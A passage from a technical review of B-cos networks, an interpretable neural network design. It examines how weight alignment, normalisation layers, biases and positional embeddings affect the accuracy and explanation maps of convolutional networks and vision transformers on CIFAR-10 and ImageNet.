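B-cos with B = 2 existed before 2022, as Böhle and colleagues acknowledge. In *Decoupled Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) split the dot product into a function of the vectors' lengths and a function of their angle, and tried replacements for each. One of their combinations multiplies the input's length by the squared cosine, keeping the cosine's original sign, which is B-cos at B = 2. They wanted better accuracy, faster training and more resistance to adversarial attacks, and did not use the operator to explain the network's decisions.

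Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that such a network needs no activation function. On CIFAR-100, a nine-layer network with this operator and no ReLU had a test error of 24.36%. An ordinary network of the same shape had an error of 26.01% with ReLU and 58.24% without it. All three used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Without batch normalisation, the network with the squared cosine failed to converge.

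Böhle and colleagues also removed batch normalisation and ran into a similar problem. As B increased, the signal decayed from layer to layer until the outputs were zero and training stalled. They fixed this by multiplying every layer's output by a hand-chosen constant. The map stays exact because the constant can go into the matrix, but the need for it gives some evidence of how well the weights align.

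### Why training should align the weights

The argument that the maps should be readable is the same as for the CoDA networks. The network's output has an upper limit, which it reaches only if every unit's weights point in the same direction as the unit's input. Training a network to maximise its output over a set of images should therefore align its weights with those images.

Böhle and colleagues again use binary cross-entropy to train the network as a classifier. This loss is lower when the correct class has a large logit, so the weights need to match patterns that are typical of that class and rare in others. A larger B reduces the output more when alignment is poor, which should strengthen this effect.

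*B-cos GNNs* (2026), a recent extension to graphs, likewise treats alignment as what separates these maps from those of ReLU networks.

### A tendency, not a theorem

The argument is plausible, but it proves less than it seems to. In the two-layer example, each first-layer unit can return at most 5 for the input (3, 4). The network's output is largest, at 7.07, when both units return 5, giving a = (5, 5), and the last unit's weights point along a. But then both first-layer units must have the weights (0.6, 0.8), so the second adds no information about the input.

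Likewise, the units in any layer all reach their limit on the same input only if their weights all point the same way. Such a layer is useless for telling classes apart. It also can't be optimal for two images at once, because a fixed vector cannot point along two different inputs. A trained classifier therefore has to stay below the limit and trade alignment on some inputs against alignment on others, and the argument doesn't determine the resulting balance.

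The scaling constants suggest that trained networks stay very far below the limit on their output. For the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network at B = 2, Böhle and colleagues list a factor of about 18 per layer and divide the final output by a temperature of 100. Over nine layers, these constants raise the limit by a factor of almost 2 billion, yet a logit of about 10 is enough for a near-certain prediction. If all units were well aligned, the signal would not have decayed and the constants would have been unnecessary. With a typical cosine of 0.3, however, each layer would pass on 9% of the possible signal, and less than a billionth would remain after nine layers.

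The networks therefore don't become readable by approaching their limit, but a weaker version of the argument holds. When the length of the weights is fixed, the main way to increase a unit's output is to align its weights with its input, and training will increase this alignment wherever doing so lowers the loss.

When B is large, this push is also much stronger for units already close to their inputs than for those far away. For an input of length 1, the output grows with the cosine c at a rate of B|c|^(B−1), compared with a constant rate of 1 in a linear unit. At B = 2.5, the rate is 2.1 for a cosine of 0.9 but only 0.08 for a cosine of 0.1.

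*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosines between weights and inputs in B-cos language models trained with different values of B. A larger B generally gave better alignment, but at B = 2.5 some weight-input pairs aligned very poorly. These cosines test the alignment argument more directly than any heatmap score does, and they support it as a tendency with exceptions.

The loss function also rewards strongly negative logits for the wrong classes, and the weights for a wrong class can produce these by pointing away from the input. Böhle and colleagues reduce this incentive by adding a fixed constant to every logit. On ImageNet the constant is log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, so a class that gets no evidence has a probability of 1%. A wrong class then adds little to the loss if its output stays near zero, while the correct class still needs a large positive output. But in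 2023 they found that some networks with normalisation layers still relied on evidence against the wrong classes.

### Raising B on CIFAR-10

To test the effect of B, Böhle and colleagues trained seven versions of a plain network of nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, each with MaxOut and a different value of B. The series starts at B = 1, where the network is piecewise linear, like a conventional ReLU network.

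| B | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% |
| 1.25 | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.7% |
| 1.75 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 93.2% |
| 2.25 | 92.6% |
| 2.5 | 92.4% |

Accuracy peaks at B = 1.25 and then falls by 1.4 points as B increases. The best result is about level with the 93.6% of the strongest ResNet that Böhle and colleagues cite. Without MaxOut, the network reached 91.5% at B = 2, compared with 91.2% for ResNet-20, so the B-cos transformation alone can produce a decent classifier.

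As B increased, localisation scores in the grid pointing game rose significantly and the weights began to look like the objects in the images. For a picture of a horse, the row of W(x) for "horse" resembles the animal much more at B = 2.5 than at B = 1. Raising B seems to reduce accuracy only from B = 2 upwards.

The experiment does not isolate B, however, because the layer constant and the temperature changed along with it. In the CoDA networks, changing the temperature alone was enough to change localisation. It is also unclear which constants the networks used. In the 2022 supplement, the temperature rises from 0.001 at B = 1 to 1,000 at B = 2.5, but in 2023 Böhle and colleagues published the same accuracies with temperatures that fall as B rises. B is probably the main cause, given how directly it penalises poor alignment, but this series does not show how large its effect is.

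### Four ImageNet architectures

The B-cos transformation's main practical advantage over the CoDA networks is that it fits into existing designs. Böhle and colleagues took four standard image networks and replaced every convolution and fully connected layer with a B-cos version using MaxOut. They removed the ReLUs, max pooling and batch normalisation, then trained the resulting networks from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the training images).

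| Architecture | Conventional (%) | B-cos (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 69.6 | +0.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.3 | −1.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 71.7 | −1.6 |
| InceptionNet (v3) | 77.3 | 75.4 | −1.9 |

These are small losses for such drastic changes, especially since Böhle and colleagues used one simple training procedure for all four networks. When they trained the DenseNet for 200 epochs with a better learning-rate schedule, it matched the conventional network's 74.4%. But they downloaded the conventional networks already trained and did not give them the same extra training.

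The B-cos networks are also larger because MaxOut needs two weight vectors per neuron. The B-cos DenseNet-121 has 15.8 million parameters, compared with 7.9 million for the original. Böhle and colleagues also tested B-cos DenseNets of about the original's size. A narrower one with 8.0 million parameters reached 73.2% accuracy, and one without MaxOut reached 72.6%. These interpretable versions were 1.2 to 1.8 points less accurate than the original, though later B-cos networks with normalisation layers came closer to some of their conventional counterparts.

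B-cos networks are also slower than conventional networks of the same size. For each image patch, a B-cos layer computes the patch's length, the cosine and the scaling factor in addition to the ordinary convolution, and it must also normalise the weights. These extra steps increased training and inference time by up to 60%, though Böhle and colleagues expected an optimised implementation to reduce this considerably. The overhead seems acceptable compared with that of the original CoDA networks.

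### Localisation against post-hoc methods

Böhle and colleagues then used the grid pointing game to compare the contribution maps with seven post-hoc methods on all four networks: the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradCAM, LIME and RISE. The contribution maps scored highest on every network, with near-perfect scores.

As in their CoDA tests, Böhle and colleagues also applied the post-hoc methods to conventional networks, here the original versions of the four architectures. No method localised the classes in a conventional network better than the contribution maps did in its B-cos counterpart. LIME and GradCAM often scored well, but their scores varied widely from grid to grid. GradCAM also explains only 1 of the DenseNet's 121 layers, and LIME needs many runs of the network for each image (500 in these tests), whereas a contribution map takes one forward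 and one backward pass.

The comparison between networks has the same weakness as before, because a B-cos network may simply rely on features that are more specific to each class. The comparison on a single network avoids this problem, and the result for Input×Gradient is especially informative. Return to the unit with weights (1, 0) and the input (3, 4) at B = 2:

W(x) = (0.6, 0), contributions (1.8, 0)

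gradient = (0.984, −0.288), contributions (2.95, −1.15)

Both pairs of contributions add up to 1.8 because doubling the input of a B-cos network without biases doubles its output, and for any function that scales this way, the gradient times the input equals the output. Input×Gradient is therefore as complete as the contribution map on these networks, apart from the fixed constant added to each logit, so completeness is no reason to prefer one over the other.

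The gradient and W(x) differ because the gradient also accounts for changes in the scaling factor. Increasing the second entry turns the input away from the weights and lowers the output, so the gradient gives that entry a negative score. W(x) holds the scaling factor fixed and gives the entry a score of zero, even though deleting it would raise the output from 1.8 to 3. The argument for W(x) is that its rows are the weights training has aligned, and the localisation scores support this. W(x) is therefore the more readable explanation, but both are complete, and W(x) isn't the only correct one.

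### Drawing the map in colour

Most heatmaps show one number per pixel. The weights of a B-cos network can be shown as a colour picture, because the network uses the same six-channel encoding as the CoDA networks, in which a pixel's direction determines its colour. Alignment pushes the weights at each pixel towards that direction, so the weights also correspond to a colour. Alignment does not constrain their length, which determines how visible the pixel is in the picture.

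To draw the picture for a class, Böhle and colleagues keep only the pixels whose total contribution to the class is positive. At each of these pixels, they rescale the weights for r and 1 − r to add up to 1, and do the same for green and blue. For example, weights of 0.03 on r and 0.01 on 1 − r become 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a red value of 0.75. The pixel's opacity is the length of its weight vector divided by a value near the top of the range of lengths in that image, capped at 1.

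The resulting pictures look like cut-outs of the object, although the procedure copies no colours from the photograph. The pictures for a great grey owl or a school bus show specific regions of the image. Those for some gondolas and golf carts include the background, as one would expect if the network uses the surroundings as evidence.

The pictures are persuasive, but they omit all pixels that count against the class, and pixels with short weight vectors are nearly transparent. The colour at a pixel shows the direction of its weights, not how much the pixel contributed. The contribution map shows this better, and the localisation scores measure that map.

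The contribution maps for two classes can be subtracted from each other because both are linear in the same input. The difference shows which parts of the image favour one class over the other, which helps when a prediction is uncertain. The network gives each class its own yes-or-no probability, and for one photograph of a bird it gave 97.6% to "goldfinch" and 94.08% to "bunting". Böhle and colleagues found that their ambiguous images contained features of both classes.

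### Neurons that respond to watermarks

The linear map can be drawn as a picture for neurons inside the network, just as it can for classes. Böhle and colleagues looked at the neurons that responded most strongly in the B-cos DenseNet-121. Early neurons responded to simple shapes such as curves. In layer 87 they found neurons for wheels, faces and eyes, and in layer 120 one for streetcars. They checked five of the layer 87 neurons by hand on 100 images each, and each neuron's pictures reliably showed the same concept despite changes in colour, size and pose. These neurons were among the most active, so they may not be typical of the rest.

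Several neurons in layer 87 responded to watermarks. Böhle and colleagues inspected the 500 images that most strongly activated one of these neurons, number 341, and found that it consistently responded to text in the image or printed over it. The images came from only a fraction of the 1,000 classes, and some classes appeared far more often than others. A watermark therefore helps predict the class of an ImageNet image, even though it has nothing to do with the object.

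Explanations are meant to make discoveries like this possible, since accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to suspect that the network had learned to detect watermarks. The skewed distribution shows that the clue is informative, but not how often it decides a prediction. Finding that out would require removing the watermarks and seeing which predictions change.

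## Normalisation, biases and accuracy in B-cos networks on ImageNet

Each layer of a deep network makes its signal larger or smaller. Over 50 layers, halving the signal at each layer shrinks it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and doubling it enlarges it by the same factor. The gradients that drive training pass back through the same layers and shrink or grow in the same way. In their 2022 networks, Böhle and colleagues countered the decay with constants they chose by hand and left an automatic method for future work.

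Most image networks use normalisation layers, which measure the size of the signal and rescale it. These layers also add bias terms, but a B-cos network's contribution map is complete only if the network has no biases. Böhle and colleagues combined normalisation layers with B-cos networks in the 2023 version of their paper, which a journal published in 2024.

### The constants in a normalisation layer

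*Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced the best-known type of normalisation layer. For each value x it computes

Norm(x) = γ × (x − m) / s + β

where m is a mean, s is a standard deviation, and γ and β are trainable numbers. During training, m and s come from the current batch of images. Afterwards, batch normalisation uses stored averages, so m and s are the same for every image.

Suppose m = 3, s = 2, γ = 1.5 and β = 0.4. An input of 5 gives 1.5 × (5 − 3)/2 + 0.4 = 1.9. Multiplying out the formula gives

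Norm(x) = 0.75x − 1.85

so the layer consists of a weight of 0.75 and a bias of −1.85. The stored mean contributes −2.25 of that bias and β contributes the rest.

Many trained networks depend heavily on these constants. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers, and most of the modern ones stopped working. Only the six without batch normalisation kept working, and five of those lost less than 1% in accuracy.

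### Division as an input-dependent weight

Other normalisation layers always compute m and s from the current image, so dividing by s is non-linear. Böhle and colleagues treat γ/s as a weight that depends on the input, like the scaling factor in a B-cos unit.

For example, take the two values (2, 6), with γ = 1 and β = 0. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so the layer returns (−1, 1). Subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, because the mean is a weighted sum of the inputs. The first output is (2 − (2 + 6)/2)/2 = 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = −1. For this input, the layer multiplies by a matrix with rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25) and adds no constant.

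Making these layers bias-free requires removing only β. Batch normalisation also requires removing the stored mean, since it does not come from the current image. The bias-free version of the earlier example is 0.75x, which returns 3.75 for an input of 5.

Böhle and colleagues took this bias-free normalisation from research on removing noise from photographs. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports that networks without bias terms worked almost perfectly at noise levels more than ten times those in training.

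When the standard deviation comes from the image, Input×Gradient is no longer a complete explanation. Doubling the input from (2, 6) to (4, 12) leaves the output at (−1, 1), because the standard deviation doubles as well. If scaling the input up or down never changes the output, Input×Gradient adds up to zero, whatever the output is. Both Input×Gradient and W(x)x were complete in the 2022 networks, but only W(x)x is still complete with this kind of normalisation.

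Normalisation also weakens the argument for why the maps should be readable. That argument assumed that a unit could produce a large output only by aligning its weights with its input. A normalisation layer removes this limit by scaling up the output of a badly aligned unit. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on converting pretrained networks, points out that batch normalisation cancels any change in the length of a unit's weights. Fixing that length at 1 therefore has no effect when batch normalisation follows.

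Bias-free batch normalisation preserves the ratio between a unit's outputs for different inputs. Suppose a unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one input and 0.3 with another of the same length. A linear unit gives outputs in the ratio 2 to 1, whereas a B-cos unit at B = 2 gives 4 to 1. A larger B therefore still favours weights that match particular inputs closely, and the localisation scores on ImageNet suggest that this is enough to keep the linear maps readable.

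### How much the biases decide

To see whether the constants matter in B-cos networks, Böhle and colleagues left them in and trained B-cos versions of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with different normalisation layers. The output is then W(x)x + b(x), and the contribution map covers only W(x)x. For each test image, they computed how much of the gap between the two highest class logits came from b(x).

Suppose the top two logits are 9 and 5, and the biases contribute 3.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The biases then account for 3 of the 4-point gap, or 75%. A map showing why the network scored the first class higher would explain only the remaining 25%.

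| Normalisation | Mean and variance over | Effect of the biases |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | one channel, across all images in the batch | most of the gap |
| Instance | one channel of one image | most of the gap |
| Layer | all channels and positions of one image | not decisive |
| Position | all channels at one position | seemed to favour the second class |

Later layers weight the constants differently for each image, so the term b(x) carries information about the image that the map cannot assign to any pixel. Böhle and colleagues therefore set all biases to zero in their convolutional networks for ImageNet, except the fixed constant added to every logit.

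Removing biases is not enough to make a map readable. Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced the biases of an ordinary ResNet-50 to zero while continuing to train it, and recovered over 99% of its performance. The attribution maps of its middle layers became more accurate, but the best maps, which came from the top two layers, did not improve. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), however, found that removing biases made attributions more correct on ImageNet. Both results are consistent with the B-cos design, which relies on alignment to make the maps readable.

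### A constant from the edge of the image

Some networks learned to add a constant to their class scores even without bias terms. Böhle and colleagues noticed that the maps of these networks, including a ResNet-18, highlighted the edges of every photograph. The edges added a large positive amount to the score of every class, and the object in the photograph then lowered the scores of the wrong classes.

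A made-up example with three classes shows what this does to a map. The photograph shows a cat.

| Contribution from | "cat" | "dog" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the image | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The animal | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Logit | 6 | −6 | −6 |

The contribution map for "cat" is exact and complete, but it places all of the contribution at the edge of the picture and none on the cat. A person looking at it would think that the network recognises cats by the border of the photograph. The cat does determine the network's answer, but only the maps for "dog" and "car" show this.

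The edges of the image are probably a convenient source for a constant because convolutional networks usually pad the image with zeros. No real colour is zero in all six channels of a pixel, so the border is easy to detect in any photograph.

Böhle and colleagues tested their interpretation of the maps by subtracting the average over all classes from each class's map. In the example, the averages are 6 for the edge and −8 for the animal, so the corrected map for "cat" has 0 on the edge and 8 on the animal. The corrected maps of the ResNet-18 likewise highlighted the objects. However, a corrected map explains how far a class's logit lies above the average logit, and no longer adds up to the logit itself.

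### Changing the targets

Böhle and colleagues suspected that the loss function, by rewarding very negative logits, led the network to use the object mainly as evidence against the wrong classes. Evidence for the right class would work equally well, because contributions of 6, −6 and −6 from the animal alone would produce the same logits and therefore the same loss.

They had already tried to discourage negative evidence by adding a fixed constant to each logit. For C classes, the constant in the journal version is log(1/(C − 1)), which is about −6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A class with no evidence then has a probability of 1/C, or 0.1%. Each such wrong class adds only about 0.001 to the loss, but 999 of them add about 1. Once the network is confident in the right class, most of the remaining loss comes from the wrong ones, and the network can still reduce it by lowering their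 scores.

The solution was to change the target encoding, which sets the target probability for each class during training. The usual target is 1 for the right class and 0 for all others. Böhle and colleagues raised the target for the wrong classes to 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The loss for a wrong class is now lowest when the evidence for it adds up to exactly zero, and lowering its score further increases the loss. A network that adds 6 to every class from the edge must now subtract exactly 6 from each wrong class, so the addition does not help it reduce the loss.

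After this change, the ResNet-18's maps focused on the objects. The evidence is a set of example images, but the difference in them is clear. Böhle and colleagues changed the training, on the principle that "you get what you optimise for", rather than keeping the network and showing users the corrected maps. I think they were right, because the original maps accurately showed the network's odd behaviour.

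### The constant inside the six channels

The six-channel encoding also contains a constant. Take the red value r of one pixel, with a weight w on r and a weight v on 1 − r. Their joint contribution is

wr + v(1 − r) = v + (w − v)r

The left side has no bias, but writing the same quantity using only r, as on the right side, introduces the constant v. A bias-free map on six channels is therefore the same as a map on the usual three channels with a constant for each colour of each pixel.

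In an ordinary network such constants would belong to b(x), and the heatmap would omit them. With six channels, the map assigns them to pixels, which is useful for dark pixels. If r = 0.1 and the weights align with the pixel, say w = 0.1 and v = 0.9, the contribution is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. With three channels, the same 0.82 would be split into a constant of 0.9 and a colour contribution of −0.08.

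But a pixel can also receive credit when its colour makes no difference. If w = v = 1, the contribution is 1 for any r. The six entries of a pixel always add up to 3, so a linear unit with equal weights on all of them returns the same value for any colour. A B-cos unit with B = 2 comes fairly close to this, with outputs ranging from 0.87 for black or white to 1.22 for medium grey. So a network could produce something like a bias anywhere in the image, although the effect was most visible at the edges.

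A bias-free network returns zero for an input of zero, so its contributions measure the difference from that input. In the six-channel encoding, an input of zero is not black or any other colour, so no image can match this baseline. The converted networks of Arya and colleagues subtract the average colour first, which makes an average-coloured pixel the zero point.

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) lowered the contrast of ImageNet images by multiplying them by a factor below 1. An ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy, while one without biases lost none, because its logits all shrank by the same factor. Removing biases does not guarantee the same robustness in a six-channel network, because lowering the contrast this way reduces r but increases 1 − r, which changes the input's direction.

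### Accuracy and localisation on ImageNet

Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos versions of eleven standard convolutional networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs, and four networks for 600 epochs with much stronger data augmentation. They used B = 2, and most of the networks had no MaxOut or other activation function. The localisation scores come from the grid pointing game with 3 × 3 grids of images.

| Network | Epochs | B-cos accuracy (%) | Difference from conventional (points) | Localisation (%) |
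|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90 | 69.0 | −1.4 | 85.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 90 | 68.7 | −1.1 | 86.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 90 | 72.1 | −1.2 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9 | −0.2 | 90.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 90 | 76.3 | −1.1 | 91.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 76.6 | −1.7 | 91.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90 | 73.6 | −0.8 | 92.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 90 | 76.6 | −0.5 | 93.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 90 | 75.0 | −0.6 | 91.8 |
| DenseNet-201 | 90 | 75.6 | −1.3 | 93.0 |
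| ResNeXt-50 | 90 | 75.6 | −2.0 | 91.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 600 | 79.5 | −1.4 | 86.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2 | −2.1 | 85.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5 | −5.0 | 69.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 600 | 79.7 | −4.4 | 81.4 |

All the B-cos networks are less accurate than their conventional counterparts, but most of the losses are small. Dropping MaxOut also made the networks smaller. According to the list of released models in PyPI's *B-cos Networks v2*, the B-cos DenseNet-121 has 7.95 million parameters, half as many as the 2022 version with MaxOut. It is slightly more accurate than that version and one percentage point more accurate than the 2022 version without MaxOut.

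The ConvNeXt networks, a newer design, are the exception. Other researchers had carefully tuned the training procedure for the original ConvNeXt, and Böhle and colleagues expect similar tuning to help the B-cos version. Until someone does this, the design brings little benefit. The B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny has 28.5 million parameters and is about as accurate as EfficientNet-B0, a conventional network with 5.3 million parameters and an accuracy of 77.7% (*MAPS*, 2026).

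The best of these B-cos networks reaches 80.2% accuracy. CoCa, a fine-tuned conventional model, leads Codesota's May 2026 leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test*, with 91.0%, which is 10.8 points higher.

Longer training improved accuracy but reduced localisation. ResNet-152 gained 3.6 points in accuracy and lost 6.0 in localisation, and ResNet-50 gained 3.6 and lost 4.0. The longer procedure included blending two training images and pasting a piece of one into another, which may have made the networks' evidence less local. Several other settings also changed, so the cause is unclear.

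Böhle and colleagues also ran Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, on both kinds of network. It scored between 21% and 27% on the conventional networks trained for 90 epochs, and between 43% and 63% on their B-cos versions. The contribution maps scored 86% to 93%. Integrated Gradients did about twice as well on the B-cos networks, so part of the improvement comes from the network itself rather than the explanation method. The rest comes from reading W(x) directly.

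Keeping only the pixels with the largest contributions, about 2.5% of each grid, raised the maps' scores further. Small contributions in the wrong cells therefore explain part of the gap to a perfect score.

### Baselines without biases

Böhle and colleagues also compared B-cos networks with conventional networks that they trained without biases. They argue that this puts the two designs "on an equal footing", because B-cos networks have no biases either. The B-cos networks did better in nine of eleven cases, by up to 6.2 points.

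The differences they list imply the following accuracies for the conventional networks.

| Conventional network | With biases (%) | Without biases (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.4 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.5 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 70.1 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 73.4 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 1.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 5.7 |

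Without biases, ResNet-101 does worse than ResNet-34, which has a third as many layers, and DenseNet-161 does worse than the smaller DenseNet-121. When a larger network does worse than a smaller one of the same design, its training probably went badly. The B-cos networks have their largest advantages over these two larger baselines.

Other experiments found smaller losses from removing biases. Hesse and colleagues trained three conventional networks without them and measured top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses. The losses were 0.2 points for VGG-16, 0.7 for AlexNet and 1.4 for a variant of ResNet-50. Top-5 losses tend to be smaller than losses in ordinary accuracy, so the two are not directly comparable. In *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016), a small network lost 2.6 points of ordinary accuracy. Grabska-Barwińska's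 ResNet-50 lost under 1% of its performance when its biases were removed gradually, and Arya and colleagues found no loss when they fine-tuned a converted ResNet-18 without biases.

A loss of one to three points therefore seems normal, while losses of five to seven points look like training failures. The comparison is reasonable for the smaller networks, where it suggests that most of the accuracy gap comes from the missing biases and little from the B-cos transformation. It doesn't show that the B-cos versions of ResNet-101 or DenseNet-161 are better than a well-trained bias-free network.

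For someone choosing between the two designs, the relevant comparison is between a B-cos network and an ordinary network with biases, since an ordinary network has no need to drop them. B-cos networks trained for 90 epochs are on average 1.1 points less accurate than ordinary networks with biases.

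## B-cos vision transformers

All the B-cos networks described so far slide small filters over the image. Vision transformers (ViTs), which now often outperform filter-based networks, instead cut the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the attention layer, every token takes in information from all the others, however far apart they are in the image. The MLP, a pair of ordinary layers, then processes each token separately. Neither part depends on the order of the tokens, so before the first block, most ViTs add to each token a positional embedding, a learned list of numbers that marks the token's place in the image.

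The B-cos transformation applies to the patch layer and the MLPs without further changes because both have direct counterparts in convolutional networks. Attention and positional embeddings have no such counterparts, and only attention is easy to include in the linear map.

### Attention as a matrix that depends on the input

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. The product of one token's query with another's key is a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

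Suppose an image has only two patches, whose tokens are the single numbers 2 and 1. Queries and keys equal the tokens, and values are half the tokens. The first token's scores are 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 1 = 2, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Its output is

0.88 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.12 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.94

For this image, the layer therefore multiplies the tokens (2, 1) by the row (0.44, 0.06). The row takes the attention weights as given and does not explain how they arose from the image. For any number of tokens, the formula is

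Attention(X) = A(X) V X = W(X) X

where A(X) holds the attention weights and V computes the values. Böhle and colleagues point out that attention is thus dynamic linear already, without any modification. The same formula works for text, and Wang and colleagues use it in their B-cos language models.

The gradient again differs from the map. In the example, the gradient for the first token is 0.60 instead of 0.44, because increasing that token also increases its attention weight. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of every layer of a conventional ViT into the matrix the layer applies and a term for how that matrix changes with the input. Even without the second term, the maps of conventional ViTs often contained grid-like patterns from the patches and attention layers.

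Most ViTs use several attention heads, which are attention layers working in parallel, and combine their outputs with a further matrix U. This step is also linear for a given input. Each attention layer and each MLP adds its result to the tokens it received, so its matrix has the form M + I, where I is the identity matrix. For a ViT with two blocks, the whole product is

W(x) = W_class × W_MLP2 × W_att2 × W_MLP1 × W_att1 × W_tokens

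where every factor depends on the image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, built ViTs around this product.

### Which layers become B-cos layers

In the journal version of the B-cos paper, the patch layer, the MLPs, the classifier and the matrix U all become B-cos layers, while the queries, keys and values remain linear. Böhle and colleagues chose this arrangement because it gave the best results, and they suggest that linear scores may suit the softmax better. One possible reason is that a B-cos layer shrinks its output when alignment is poor. If the scores 4 and 2 shrank to 0.4 and 0.2, the attention weights would be 0.55 and 0.45, and the token would draw almost equally on both patches.

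Alignment also matters less for queries and keys, because they affect W(x) only through the attention weights, whereas the value matrix V is a factor in W(x) itself. In *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, the values are therefore B-cos outputs, like those of U. Accuracy was similar whether V and U used B = 1 or B = 2. The other layers used B = 2 in both cases, which Böhle and colleagues think already provides enough alignment pressure.

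The position of the normalisation layer mattered more. A conventional ViT normalises the tokens before computing the queries, keys and values, which removes any signal strength gained from well-aligned earlier layers. Böhle and colleagues normalised them only for the queries and keys. This improved accuracy, especially when few convolutional layers came before the transformer. In one such network with the usual arrangement, the attention layers' outputs were about 100,000 times smaller than the tokens they were added to, so attention hardly affected the result. The journal version keeps the normalisation layers but removes their biases, as in the convolutional networks.

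In *B-Cos Aligned Transformers Learn Human-Interpretable Features*, Tran, Lahiani and colleagues (2024) converted every linear layer, including those that compute queries and keys, to B-cos form. When trained from scratch, their networks were about 2% less accurate than ordinary ViTs on images of colorectal tissue and 3% less accurate on white blood cells. Two medical experts, who did not know which network had produced which heatmap, ranked the B-cos heatmaps higher. But the heatmaps came from the last layer's attention and from a post-hoc method, so the study supports B-cos training but did not test W(x) as an explanation.

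### The contribution of position

A positional embedding E is added to the tokens X, so the rest of the network receives X + E. Its output is

W(X + E) = WX + WE

where W is the matrix that the network applies to the sum. The contribution map covers WX, the part that comes from the image. WE is a bias in the sense of the earlier sections, and the map omits it.

In the two-patch example, suppose 1.5 of the first token and 0.8 of the second come from the image, and the remaining 0.5 and 0.2 come from the position embeddings. The image then contributes 0.44 × 1.5 + 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.71 to the output of 0.94. The position embeddings contribute the other 0.23, about a quarter of the total. A heatmap of the image contributions would not show this part.

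Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the explanations incomplete with respect to the image. They report that the embeddings did not make the maps less interpretable, and leave a design without them to future work. But interpretability scores can't show how much the incompleteness matters, because the grid pointing game measures how the positive contributions in a map are distributed, not how much of the logit the map covers. Measuring WE's share of the gap between the top two classes, as they did earlier for biases, would show how much it matters.

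In conventional transformers, the positional part can be important. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, proved that layer-wise relevance propagation, a post-hoc method, loses part of the score it passes backwards if it ignores the positional embeddings. When they included position in the heatmaps of DeiT, a conventional ViT, the network's predictions held up better as they removed the pixels rated least important, with an average gain of 4 points over three model sizes. Heatmaps from position alone looked about as good as the standard ones and often covered more of the object.

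*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* avoids the problem by leaving out the embeddings. Each attention head instead learns a matrix with one number for every pair of positions. The network either adds these numbers to the attention scores or applies a separate softmax to them and multiplies the attention weights by the result. For example, if the learned factors for the first token are 0.9 and 0.1, multiplying changes its attention weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.79 and 0.01, and its output becomes 0.80. Position now affects how much each patch contributes, but the output still consists entirely of contributions from the patches.

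Böhle and colleagues give a different reason for this design. Adding a positional embedding changes the token, so a B-cos layer's weights would have to match combinations of content and position, such as a beak in the upper left, and the network might generalise poorly. The multiplied version was significantly more accurate than embeddings at every size tested, although early experiments with conventional ViTs showed no such benefit.

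The journal version went back to the less complete of the two designs. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) finds that position information improves accuracy only on datasets where position helps to predict the class. On other datasets, a designer could restore completeness by dropping the position embeddings, with little loss of accuracy.

### Accuracy by size

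Böhle and colleagues trained B-cos ViTs in four sizes (Tiny, Small, Base and Large) from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They also trained versions with a stem of four convolutional layers in front of the transformer. They trained the conventional baselines themselves with the same procedure, which they did not do in their tests of convolutional networks, so this comparison is fairer.

| Network | B-cos accuracy (%) | Conventional accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
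|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 60.0 | 70.3 | −10.3 |
| ViT-S | 69.2 | 74.4 | −5.2 |
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 75.3 | −0.9 |
| ViT-L | 75.1 | 75.8 | −0.7 |
| ViT-Ti with stem | 67.3 | 72.6 | −5.3 |
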